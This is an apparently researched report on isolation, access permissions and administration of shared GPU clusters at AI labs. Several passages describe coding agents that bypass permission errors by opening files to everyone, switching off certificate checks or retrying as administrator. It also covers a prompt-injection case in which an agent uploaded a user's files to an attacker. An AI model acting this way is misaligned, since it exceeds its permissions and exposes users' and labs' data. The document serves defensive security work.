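# Access controls, logging and source control on shared GPU clusters in AI research labs

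## How a shared GPU cluster works and who can affect it

A GPU cluster is a set of computers, joined by a fast network, that many people use as one large machine. Each computer is called a node and often holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Researchers rarely choose their own nodes. They submit jobs, which are single program runs such as a training run or an evaluation, and a program called the scheduler manages the queue and picks each job's nodes and start time. Sharing a cluster saves a lot of money, but it also means that a researcher's job runs alongside other people's jobs, reads files that other people may be able to change, and depends on software that others maintain.

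### Why labs pool GPUs, and how big the pools are

The most obvious reason to share GPUs is their price. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) puts a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. Each researcher's demand also varies. Someone may need one GPU for debugging today and several hundred for a month in the spring, and private machines would stand idle in between. In *OpenAI* (2018), a case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, OpenAI's then head of infrastructure, Christopher Berner, said that several teams ran experiments on whichever cluster had free capacity. He added that the lab's own hardware was much cheaper than the cloud as long as utilisation stayed high.

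Jobs on a pooled cluster can still wait a long time while its GPUs are underused. On the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues measured, the median job requesting one GPU queued for nearly two hours and the median job requesting several queued for two days, yet the GPUs' computing units averaged 29% utilisation. The researchers favour running several jobs on one GPU at once, which would recover capacity but also put different users' programs on the same GPU.

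Figures on whole clusters are patchy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta and is still a useful starting point. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) covers a single project on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, in which one team adapted large language models to medical work. The newest count is in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), which logged a general scientific cluster at Harvard in July 2026.

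| Cluster | Data from | GPUs | Activity | Job mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, general (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2023–24 | 16,000 | 7,200 jobs a day | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 66% of GPU time |
| Meta, vision (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2023–24 | 8,000 | 4,400 jobs a day | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 52% of GPU time |
| Princeton (Sheinberg and colleagues) | Fall 2024 | 319 | 7,399 jobs from 150 users in ten days | 95% of jobs asked for one GPU |
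| SAKURAONE (Konishi and colleagues) | Early 2025 | 800 | One project | 76.9% of jobs ran on one node and took 1.8% of GPU time; jobs on 17 or more nodes were 3.3% of jobs and took 73.3% |
| Harvard (Zheng and colleagues) | July 2026 | 2,000 | 7.09 million jobs from 1,611 users in 26 days | Users running coding agents submitted 55.8% of jobs |

Harvard's job count includes a lot of ordinary scientific computing that never uses a GPU, so it is a poor guide to an AI company's queue. The split between small and large jobs probably does apply to AI companies, since it appears both at Meta and on the Japanese cluster, SAKURAONE. At Meta, over 90% of jobs needed less than one node, which leaves room for another user's job on the same node. The few large runs hold most of the value, and some give a colleague a long time to change their files. On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of jobs using 17 to 32 nodes ran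 for more than a week.

### The parts of a cluster

A researcher first connects to a login node, a shared computer for editing files, preparing data and submitting jobs. The jobs run on compute nodes. Both kinds of node use the same file system, which at Meta held home directories, Python environments (the sets of installed packages that a program uses) and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

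The scheduler is usually Slurm or Kubernetes. Slurm consists of a central controller and a small program on every node that waits for work, runs it, reports the result and waits again. The *Overview* from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, compares this program to a remote shell.

Outsiders tend to forget four other important services. The code repository stores the lab's programs and the history of every change. A container registry stores containers, which are packaged programs that run with their own view of files and processes but use the node's operating system kernel. A package mirror keeps local copies of public software libraries so jobs don't have to download them from the internet. The identity service checks who is logging in and passes the result to the other parts of the cluster. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, lists GPU clusters,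 Kubernetes, storage and the pipelines that build and deploy code among the things the company's security team must protect.

### The path of one experiment

Suppose a researcher runs a job to test whether a new training method improves a model. The steps below follow Slurm, because its original design paper, Jette and Grondona's *SLURM*, describes a job's route in detail. Each step gives someone else a chance to affect the job.

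1. The researcher logs in and edits a training script in a directory on the shared file system. Anyone with write access to that directory can edit the script too, and so can an administrator.

2. The researcher commits the change, which saves it to the code repository. Most of what the job will run is other people's code, for instance the part that loads data or the part that scores the model. A colleague who may write to the shared branch can alter any of it.

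3. The researcher submits the job. The request carries the working directory, the command-line options and the user's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. A changed variable can point the job at a different copy of a library, and the repository will show no trace of it.

4. The controller checks that the requested group of nodes could ever run the job, gives the job a number and places it in a queue by priority. (A job gets no GPUs unless it asks for them, as SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains.) Administrators can cancel or reorder jobs. Ordinary users can do damage here by accident: at Meta, one 1,024-GPU job failed and re-entered the queue 35 times, and in doing so pushed out other jobs 548 times.

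5. When nodes come free, the controller issues a signed credential that names the user, the job, the nodes and an expiry time. The Slurm program on each node verifies the signature and starts the job under the user's own ID. That program runs as root, the account with full control of a computer, because it has to start work on behalf of many users. Anyone else with root on the node can read or change whatever the job does there. Another user's job on the same node may be able to as well, if the isolation between them is weak.

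6. The job loads its container, its packages, its training data and perhaps an earlier checkpoint. Each of these has its own set of people who can write to it. Someone who swaps a package or edits a data file has changed the experiment without touching the script.

7. The job trains. Every node computes corrections to the model's numbers (gradients), and the nodes combine them at each step. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, warn that one corrupted gradient from one node can contaminate the update for all of them. The job also writes checkpoints at intervals and reloads the latest one after an interruption, so a change to that file carries over into the rest of the run. A checkpoint contains the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and whoever can read it can copy the model.

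8. The job ends and leaves its output in files, by default in the working directory. Anyone who can write there can edit the results, including the researcher who ran the experiment.

Long runs repeat some of these steps many times. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data across 778,135 training jobs over three months. Each of these restarts is a legitimate occasion for new code to enter a run already under way.

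Interference would also be hard to recognise. When Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in very large jobs, 41 came from user code and 21 from the infrastructure, and they could not tell which from the symptom alone. Invalid numbers in the training loss could come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. Nobody at ByteDance was looking for sabotage in that exercise, but a saboteur's change could produce the same symptoms, and an engineer would reasonably suspect the hardware or an honest mistake first.

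### Who you are and what you may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. A lab can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a perfect login check does little to protect datasets if every employee who passes it can overwrite all of them.

For authentication in Slurm, SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* tells administrators to install MUNGE, a tool that verifies the numeric user ID and group ID behind each request. Each user's IDs must be the same on every machine, and SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* specifies that all the machines must hold the same cryptographic key. Somebody who steals the key from one node could therefore forge requests in any user's name.

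In the original design, any user may submit jobs, cancel their own, and view the configuration and state of the whole system. Only privileged accounts may change the configuration or cancel other people's jobs, and they may also submit jobs as any other user. Administrators can reserve a group of nodes for a particular team.

Authentication proves control of an account but does not prove that the account's owner is at the keyboard. This matters when a password has been stolen and, increasingly, when an AI agent is using the account.

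### Slurm and Kubernetes

Slurm came out of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, where Jette and Grondona wanted a simple way to run parallel programs on thousands of Linux nodes. Their paper assumes that the cluster sits "within a single administrative domain with a common user base", but not that its network is physically secure. They therefore guarded against forged messages more than against colleagues. Slurm is still open source, though its developer, SchedMD, now belongs to Nvidia, which announced the purchase in December 2025.

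Google released Kubernetes in 2014, drawing on its experience with Borg, its internal cluster manager. The main purpose of Kubernetes was to keep long-running services such as websites alive inside containers, but AI labs adapted it to their own needs. OpenAI began running it in 2016, and Berner told CNCF that the lab used it "mainly as a batch scheduling system" and that this was probably different from what most users did.

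Slurm and Kubernetes identify people differently because of their different origins. A Slurm job runs under the researcher's own Unix account, so ordinary file ownership applies on every node it uses. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users and relies on an outside identity service for them. It gives programs service accounts, which all of a team's jobs may share. Administrators typically separate teams by dividing the cluster into namespaces and granting each team rights within its own. Slurm therefore relies on Unix to separate users, while Kubernetes relies on containers and the rules administrators write. Neither system was originally designed on the assumption that one user might attack another.

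### Four sources of harm

The most ordinary person who can disrupt a shared cluster is a careless colleague who deletes a shared directory, upgrades a package that others depend on, or submits a job that keeps crashing and restarting. Wan and colleagues treat human error as inevitable and built ByteDance's system to roll code back automatically when a run fails.

A malicious insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, intern or contractor, who misuses it. Insiders know which files matter and what a plausible bug looks like. OpenAI's advertisement lists insider threats alongside sophisticated outside adversaries, which suggests that the lab takes the risk seriously but does not show how often insiders misuse their access.

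An outsider who steals an account gets an insider's rights, and the login looks valid. Credentials leak easily on shared machines because other users may be able to read the commands a person types, and job scripts and output files stay on disk. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys (passwords for programs) in three weeks.

The fourth source is an AI agent running with a user's or a service's rights. At Harvard, 19.5% of users ran coding agents, and those users accounted for 42.7% of GPU-hours. Zheng and colleagues saw agents respond to a permission error by opening files to everyone, switching off certificate checks or retrying the command as administrator. One common deletion command ran with an empty variable in 3.5% of its uses, an error that can delete far more than intended. An agent can do all of this without bad intent if it is strongly driven to finish its task. Outsiders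 can also steer agents by hiding instructions in files the agents read, and 58.1% of agent users fetched code or packages from public sources.

Agents also make it harder to tell who did what. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which every agent runs under the user's ID and has no privileges beyond the user's. This avoids a shared credential, which is one password or key used by many people or programs, making their actions impossible to tell apart. A smaller version of the same problem remains, because the scheduler and the audit trail record the agent's jobs as the user's own. Zheng and colleagues had to infer which activity came from agents by tracing each process back to the program that started it. An agent on a service account may be even harder to trace, because no person's name is attached to the account.

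### The five controls

Labs have five main controls for limiting what these people and programs can do on a cluster, or hide there.

- Job isolation keeps one job from reading, changing or disturbing another job or the node it runs on.
- Access permissions determine which person or program may log in, read data or act as administrator.
- Commit permissions determine who may write changes into a shared code repository or one of its branches.
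- Code review requires someone other than the author to read and approve a change before it takes effect.
- An audit log records who did what and when, in a place where the people and programs it records cannot alter it.

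## What keeps one job away from another

Two jobs on one node share its processors, memory, GPUs, temporary directories, network connection and operating system kernel. Job isolation, the first of the five controls, needs a separate mechanism for each of these, so a node can isolate some of them well and leave others unprotected.

| Layer | What a neighbouring job could do without it | Main mechanism |
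|---|---|---|
| Processes and memory | Read another job's command line, or use up the node's memory | Unix accounts, cgroups, process namespaces |
| GPU devices | Run on a GPU that belongs to another job | Device limits, GPU partitioning |
| Leftover GPU memory | Read data from the GPU's previous job | A clearing script between jobs |
| Temporary files | Read or replace files in a shared directory | Mount namespaces |
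| Network | Connect to a service that another job has opened | Network policies, user-based firewalls |
| Host kernel | Take over the node and every job on it | gVisor, virtual machines |

AI companies rarely publish their own settings, so the evidence on isolation comes mainly from software documentation and from academic and government clusters. Prout, Reuther and colleagues, who run the shared clusters at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe their approach in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024). They considered making users' programs more secure but decided against it, because researchers constantly write untested code and also run large frameworks that no cluster team could rewrite. Instead, they chose to make the cluster confine bad code. The same reasoning applies to AI labs, where researchers and their agents constantly write experimental code.

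### Processes and memory

A Slurm job runs under the researcher's own Unix account, and Linux does not normally let one ordinary user read the memory of another user's programs or stop them. Jobs that run under the same account do not have this protection from each other. Members of a team that shares a service account can therefore interfere with one another's jobs, and a coding agent that runs under a researcher's own ID can stop or alter any of that researcher's other jobs.

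Unix accounts do not limit how much of a machine each job can use, so Linux has control groups, or cgroups, for that. The kernel puts all of a job's processes into one group, including any they start later, and holds the group to a limit on processor cores, memory or devices. On Linux, Slurm uses cgroups by default to track which processes belong to which job, according to SchedMD, but an administrator has to turn on the limits. As of November 2026, the settings in SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* documentation that limit cores, memory, swap space and devices all default to "no". The sample configuration on the same page turns all four on, so SchedMD presumably expects a well-run site to do the same.

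Leaving memory unlimited on a shared node is risky even if nobody means any harm. Prout and colleagues point out that one program that requests more memory than the node has can bring down every job there. However, SchedMD warns that limiting memory can noticeably reduce how many jobs a node gets through, and advises busy sites to weigh that against the danger of a crash.

Even when jobs don't interact, other users may be able to see their details. By default, users on a shared cluster can list everyone else's processes, including the command lines that started them. Slurm shows all job information to all users unless an administrator sets the PrivateData option. Job records can include the user's name, job name, command and working directory. In an AI lab, anybody with an account could probably work out what a colleague is training and where the files are. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy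 (Admin Guide)* suggests hiding accounts, users, usage, jobs and events as a starting point.

Lincoln Laboratory hides both the process list and the job records. When SchedMD's developers announced a Slurm vulnerability in 2020, the hidden process list was already protecting the laboratory's clusters from it. Support staff still need to see whose job is overloading a node, so Prout and colleagues wrote a tool that exempts them from the restrictions.

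### Which GPUs a job can open

By default, Slurm only indicates which GPUs a job should use, by setting an environment variable called CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES. Nvidia's CUDA software reads this variable to decide where to run, but any program can overwrite it. If an administrator turns on the ConstrainDevices setting, the kernel blocks the job from opening any GPU that Slurm did not allocate to it.

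Suppose two researchers each submit a four-GPU job, and Slurm places both on the same eight-GPU node. Job A gets physical GPUs 0 to 3 and job B gets 4 to 7.

| | Device limits off | Device limits on |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that A can open | All eight | 0 to 3 |
| GPUs that B can open | All eight | 4 to 7 |
| Variable in A | 0,1,2,3 | 0,1,2,3 |
| Variable in B | 4,5,6,7 | 0,1,2,3 |
| If B changes its variable to 0,1,2,3 | B runs on A's GPUs | Nothing changes |

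In the last column, each job's GPUs are now numbered from zero. Inside job B, "GPU 0" means the first GPU that B is allowed to open, which is physical GPU 4.

With limits off, one line in B's script can put it on A's GPUs, where it competes for memory and may crash one of the two runs. This can easily happen by accident, because people copy scripts with hard-coded GPU numbers. In *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm*, an administrator, lyz (2025), describes capping a user at two GPUs, but a script that named four still ran on all four. Others on the mailing list noticed that the ConstrainDevices setting was missing. Adding it had no effect until the site upgraded its old version of Slurm.

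A broken device limit can be worse than none. In 2017 a new Slurm release numbered each job's GPUs from zero but failed to block the job from using the node's other GPUs. Adam (2017) reported in *GPU Cgroup restrictions not working* that two jobs on a four-GPU node then both tried to use the same two GPUs. SchedMD fixed the bug within days. Two anecdotes don't show how often device limits fail, but they do suggest that administrators should test the setting after every upgrade. Adam proposed an easy test, in which an administrator requests one GPU on a node that has several and then lists the GPUs the job can see. If the job can see more than one, the limit is not working.

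### Sharing a single GPU

Some labs put several jobs on one GPU to save money, so they also need isolation inside the chip. Slurm's sharding feature lets the scheduler assign several jobs to a GPU but does not isolate their processes from each other. A newer setting can cap each sharded job's GPU memory, but it is off by default and needs a recent Linux kernel. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service gives each job a percentage of the GPU, although jobs from different users take turns.

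The strongest option in Slurm's documentation is Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits some GPUs into up to seven separate instances. Slurm can treat each instance as an individual GPU and apply device limits to it.

Even MIG leaks some information between instances. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested it on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. A program in one instance could identify which language model was running in another and estimate the length of the prompts. Two cooperating programs could also pass about 8,500 bits a second between instances. At that speed, sending an API key would take a fraction of a second, while sending 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about three years.

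Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not depend on sharing that connection. Nvidia's position seems reasonable for model weights but is less convincing for passwords and keys, although a thief would first need a program running on the victim's side.

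*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that one user of an Nvidia GPU could alter another user's data on the same GPU. It left GPUs with error correction, which detects and repairs altered bits, to future work. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), an attack called GPUThor got past error correction on some workstation models and gained root on the host computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) also describes ways to gain extra privileges through GPU memory faults. These results may not carry over to large training clusters, which mostly use GPUs with a different type of memory, but they are still a good reason not to share a GPU between people who do not trust each other.

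Data can also pass between jobs that run at different times. Prout and colleagues explain that a GPU cannot detect when it is assigned to a new user, so the last job's data stays in its memory and registers. On their clusters, a script runs the manufacturer's clearing steps after each job. Clearing is still needed when every job has its own GPU, because someone else will use that GPU next.

### Temporary files

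Many programs write scratch files to /tmp or to /dev/shm, a directory held in memory. All the jobs on a node normally share both directories. If a program gives its files loose permissions, another user's job may be able to read them. A job that expects a file with a predictable name may also load one that another user planted there.

Linux namespaces can separate jobs by giving each group of processes its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace changes which files the processes see, and a process namespace changes which other processes they see. SchedMD's *Namespace Plugins* describes a Slurm feature that, if administrators turn it on, gives each job a private /tmp and /dev/shm and deletes their contents when the job ends.

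The plugin can also create a process namespace for each job. An agent running inside its own job could then no longer see or stop the researcher's other processes on that node, even though they run under the same account. Another option gives each job its own user namespace, which maps account numbers separately. According to SchedMD's *namespace.yaml*, this option needs extra kernel support if the site also wants full device limits, so an administrator who enables it may weaken those limits without noticing.

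Lincoln Laboratory went further and patched the Linux kernel so that ordinary users on its clusters cannot make a file accessible to everyone, even with an explicit command. Such a patch would have blocked the agents at Harvard that responded to a permission error by giving everyone access. File names in the shared temporary directories remain visible, as Prout and colleagues acknowledge, so a descriptive name can still reveal information.

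### Network connections and remote logins

A pod, the basic unit in Kubernetes, is one or more containers that run together. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, which covers version 1.36, by default any pod can connect to any other pod and to the outside world. A network policy lists the connections that a chosen set of pods may make or accept. Once a policy applies to a pod's incoming or outgoing connections, Kubernetes allows only the listed connections in that direction.

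This matters because a lot of cluster software doesn't check who is connecting to it. Ray, a popular framework for spreading a program across many nodes, originally shipped without authentication. Prout and colleagues similarly point out that the libraries scientific programs use to exchange messages between nodes neither encrypt the data nor check who is on the other end.

Network policies have some awkward gaps:

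- Kubernetes relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them. If the plugin does not support policies, an administrator can create one without any error and it will have no effect.
- They reliably cover only the common internet protocols (TCP, UDP and, with some plugins, SCTP).
- Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the node's own network connection, and training jobs often do this for speed.
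- A ban on all outgoing traffic, or egress, also blocks the lookup of server names. Jobs then fail to find even the servers they may use, until someone adds an exception.

Lincoln Laboratory built a firewall that filters connections by user rather than by service. When a program on one node tries to connect to a program on another, the receiving node checks who owns the calling program. It accepts the connection if both programs belong to the same user, or if the calling program's owner is in a group that the receiving program allows. Conventional firewall rules list approved services in advance, which does not suit researchers who start new ones every day. The firewall also covers most traffic on the high-speed network, because programs usually set up those links over an ordinary connection first. A program that sets up a link directly bypasses the firewall.

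Researchers who can log in to a compute node over SSH, the standard tool for remote access, can also bypass the scheduler by starting programs there without submitting a job. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes an add-on that refuses the login unless the user already has a job on that node, and puts the session under that job's limits. Slurm administrators have to install and configure it separately.

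CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, leaves this step to the customer in its managed version of Slurm. Since version 8.0 of that product, compute nodes accept SSH by default. Until the customer configures the add-on, any user with a registered key can log in to any compute node, including one running somebody else's training job, and start work that Slurm does not account for.

CoreWeave's other defaults are better than those of plain Slurm. For example, recent versions turn on the plugin that provides private temporary directories. CoreWeave also gives customers step-by-step instructions for blocking the logins, but under its recommended rule, the node skips the check if the add-on's file is missing. This avoids locking everyone out after a fault, but the nodes would also allow the logins again without warning.

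### The host kernel

The node's kernel enforces nearly all of these limits, so a job that takes control of the kernel escapes all of those at once. On a Slurm cluster, the job could then copy the cluster's shared authentication key, and the damage could spread well beyond one node.

Containers only partly protect one job from another, because every container on a node uses the same kernel. On scientific clusters they may offer hardly any protection. Prout and colleagues use Apptainer, a container system for shared clusters, which typically passes the host's network and file systems through to the job. Apptainer is convenient for packaging software but adds little separation, though the cluster's other limits still apply inside the container.

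Kubernetes is designed to keep containers separate, but whoever defines a pod can ask to remove that separation. Kubernetes' *Security* sets out three levels of restriction that an administrator can enforce. "Privileged" has no restrictions, so a pod can bypass the usual container isolation. "Baseline" blocks known ways of gaining extra privileges, such as opening the host's directories. "Restricted" also requires programs to run as an ordinary user rather than as root.

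Stronger isolation limits the job's direct access to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute handles most of the job's requests, so a flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach. A virtual machine isolates the job further by giving it a complete kernel of its own, while a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines.

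GPUs make both approaches harder, because a job has to reach the GPU through Nvidia's driver. gVisor forwards many of those requests to the driver on the host, so a job may still be able to exploit a flaw in the driver. Ordinary containers also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the GPU. The toolkit has had serious flaws two years running. In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed one that let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. It scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*.

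A different flaw with similar consequences followed in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists every version up to 1.19.0 as affected. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround for sites that cannot update. A lab that delays maintenance to avoid interrupting long training runs would stay exposed longer.

Virtual machines have also failed to keep workloads isolated. In October 2026 a flaw in the Linux kernel let a virtual machine read its host's memory in live systems at Vercel, which hosts web applications. Researchers also ran code on the host, but only in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

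On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, which operates South Korea's National AI Data Center, announced that an attacker had exploited a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, citing the company's notice, reports that the attacker reached a container and that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers had also contacted outside addresses. NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or the flaw. According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, the first attempt came on November 29, and the company had not confirmed any leak of personal data. The details may change, but the case suggests that attackers have moved from demonstrating GPU flaws to using them.

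### What stronger isolation costs

Hiding users' processes from one another does not slow a calculation down, and Prout and colleagues say that many security measures have no effect on performance. But they say the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs read memory they should not, cause a slowdown of 15% to 40%. Some operators refused to accept that slowdown, and Linux gained an option to turn the patches off.

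Those measurements date from 2018 and concern ordinary processors, so they are a poor guide to how much gVisor or a virtual machine would slow a GPU job today. A training run that spends nearly all its time on GPU arithmetic would probably slow down only a little, because it makes few system calls, while a job that opens millions of small files could slow down much more.

Labs can avoid many of these problems by giving each job its own node, but this can leave GPUs idle. A job that needs one GPU and gets a node with eight leaves seven unused. At the $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU that Sheinberg and colleagues quote, that is $210,000 to $280,000 of idle equipment. Eight such jobs would take up eight nodes, although they could all fit on one.

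Lincoln Laboratory wastes less capacity by reserving each node for one user at a time instead of one job, so the same person's jobs can share it. On eight-GPU nodes, a researcher with eight one-GPU jobs leaves no GPU idle, but eight researchers with one such job each still tie up eight nodes.

The waste across a whole cluster depends on how much of its GPU time goes to small jobs. On SAKURAONE, jobs that fitted on one node took 1.8% of GPU time. Even if each used a single GPU, giving each a full node would raise the cluster's total GPU use by about 13%. That is a real loss, but perhaps an acceptable one for a lab with valuable models to protect. On a cluster like Princeton's, where 95% of jobs asked for one GPU, the increase could be several times larger.

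Giving one user a whole node keeps other users' jobs off it, which removes most of the danger from shared memory, temporary files and GPUs. It does not clear the GPU for the next user or restrict network access. Login nodes also stay shared, which is why Prout and colleagues still hide users' processes from each other on clusters where every compute node has a single user.

### When the problem arrives with the job

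Isolation keeps jobs from interfering with each other directly, but it doesn't protect a job from problems in what it loads. Suppose two researchers run evaluations on separate nodes, with every limit in this section's table switched on, and both jobs load the lab's standard scoring library. If someone has altered that library to score certain answers higher, both jobs will produce wrong results. The limits don't prevent this because both jobs have permission to read the library.

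Shared services can also weaken the separation between jobs. Jobs need to fetch packages, load checkpoints and contact the scheduler, so an administrator has to leave those routes open. A package mirror, the kind of service involved in one incident at OpenAI, may serve every job on the cluster. Somebody who can change the packages it serves can reach all of those jobs without breaking into any node, and preventing that requires controlling who can change the mirror.

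## Who may log in, read data and act as administrator

Access permissions, the second of the five controls, determine who can change a package mirror. They apply to an identity, which may be a person's account or a program's, while isolation applies to a running job. If a researcher's account can overwrite the lab's main evaluation dataset, a bug in her script can ruin the dataset for everyone, even when her job has a node to itself, because the job runs with her permissions.

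The usual goal is least privilege: each person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed.

### Files, roles and administrators

On a shared file system, every file has an owner and a group. The owner, the group's members and everyone else each have their own permissions to read, change or run the file. Directories have separate permissions. Someone who can write to a directory can normally delete a file in it and put another in its place, even if the file is read-only. A read-only checkpoint is therefore not safe in a directory that the whole team can write to.

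Basic Unix permissions allow only one group per file. If one team needs to change a dataset and a second team should only read it, the file needs an access control list, which sets permissions for additional users and groups. Setting up the list takes longer than letting everyone read the file.

Role-based access control grants permissions by job function instead of file by file. An administrator defines a role, such as "evaluator", as a list of permitted actions, then assigns it to people, groups or programs. In Kubernetes, a role can cover one namespace or the whole cluster. Roles only add rights, so an administrator who wants to limit someone to a narrow role also has to remove any broader one.

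Unattended programs, such as a nightly evaluation, use service accounts, which can give people more access than their own roles directly grant. In Kubernetes, a researcher who is allowed to start pods in a namespace can normally run one under any service account there, and the pod then has that account's rights.

"Administrator" can mean several different things on a cluster:

| Administrator of | What that person could do |
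|---|---|
| One node | Read or change any job on it |
| The scheduler | Cancel anyone's jobs, or submit jobs as another user |
| Shared storage | Read, replace or delete datasets and checkpoints |
| The identity service | Create accounts and add them to any group |

Root on one node, as in the first row, may be enough to read other users' files across the cluster, because many shared file systems trust the user number that a node sends with each request.

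### Access that expires

An expiring grant gives someone access for a fixed period, then removes it automatically. Suppose 50 researchers each need to read model weights for three days in a 30-day month. With permanent access, a thief who takes over any of the 50 accounts can read the weights on any day. With three-day grants spread evenly over the month, only about five accounts have access at any moment, so a thief who takes over one of the 50 at random has a one-in-ten chance of being able to read the weights at that moment.

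A thief could wait for the account's next grant or request one, so expiry works much better when another person has to approve each request. Expiry also can't undo a copy made while the grant was active. A training run that lasts several weeks must save checkpoints throughout, so a three-day grant would stop it partway.

### OpenAI's system in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is an unusually detailed first-hand account of permissions at an AI lab, but parts of it are probably out of date. For example, it describes a system built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, mentions several clouds.

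Under OpenAI's 2024 system, researchers logged in through Microsoft's identity service, which checked for suspicious logins. Role-based rules in Kubernetes limited what they could do on the cluster, and further rules limited their containers' privileges and network access. To read the storage that held the weights of an unreleased model, a researcher applied through an internal service called AccessManager. It sent the request to the approvers named in the policy for that storage, and more than one of them had to agree. Access expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it.

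AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest which role to request. OpenAI wanted users to request specific roles instead of relying on broad ones that allowed too much. People checked the suggestions because the model could propose the wrong role.

Approval to access the weights did not include permission to send them elsewhere. The research environment blocked all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and OpenAI kept the list short by using private connections to cloud services.

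A short list of allowed network addresses can still let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on the company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own address, which was on the list because the product needs it to work. Anthropic now treats each listed address as permission to use every function at that address, and it blocks requests that carry anyone else's key. A cluster that allows traffic to a public storage service or code host could have the same problem.

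OpenAI also allowed for exceptions. It argued that research sometimes requires rapid changes to infrastructure, and that in some cases it is vital to relax a rule and compensate with other controls. The company did not disclose how many exceptions it had made, how long access grants lasted or how many approvers a request needed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most researchers usually had no access to weights or routinely renewed their grants.

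### What labs have disclosed since

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to model weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, for instance, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about nine days, which gives security staff time to notice the transfer.

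Anthropic and OpenAI both cut back standing access in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had reduced standing privileges in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

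OpenAI had described temporary access grants two years earlier, so some permanent privileges must have remained alongside them or been restored later. Neither company published the number of accounts before and after the cuts, so the size of the cuts is unknown.

OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. It also covers access through an interface, which lets someone use a model without copying it. Most evaluators only need to send prompts and read the answers, so labs can often withhold the weights without slowing anyone down.

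Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, according to a summary on the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell how fully any given control applies.

These measures are weakest against people with legitimate access. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy, under which Anthropic aimed to stop insiders who have no access to the systems that process weights. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. This exclusion covers even a researcher who must apply for every three-day grant. According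 to rud.is, the 2026 report also excludes sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop them.

### Why access widens

Permissions tend to grow because researchers complain the same day if they lack access they need to work, but don't notice when they have too much. Administrators who remove excess access also risk breaking a job that depends on it. Accounts and group memberships therefore outlast the projects they were for unless someone reviews them regularly.

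Access to project folders widens in a similar way. When a colleague from another team needs one file, opening the whole folder to everyone is a quick fix, and nobody has a reason to restrict it again. The coding agents at Harvard took the same shortcut when they opened files to everyone after a permission error.

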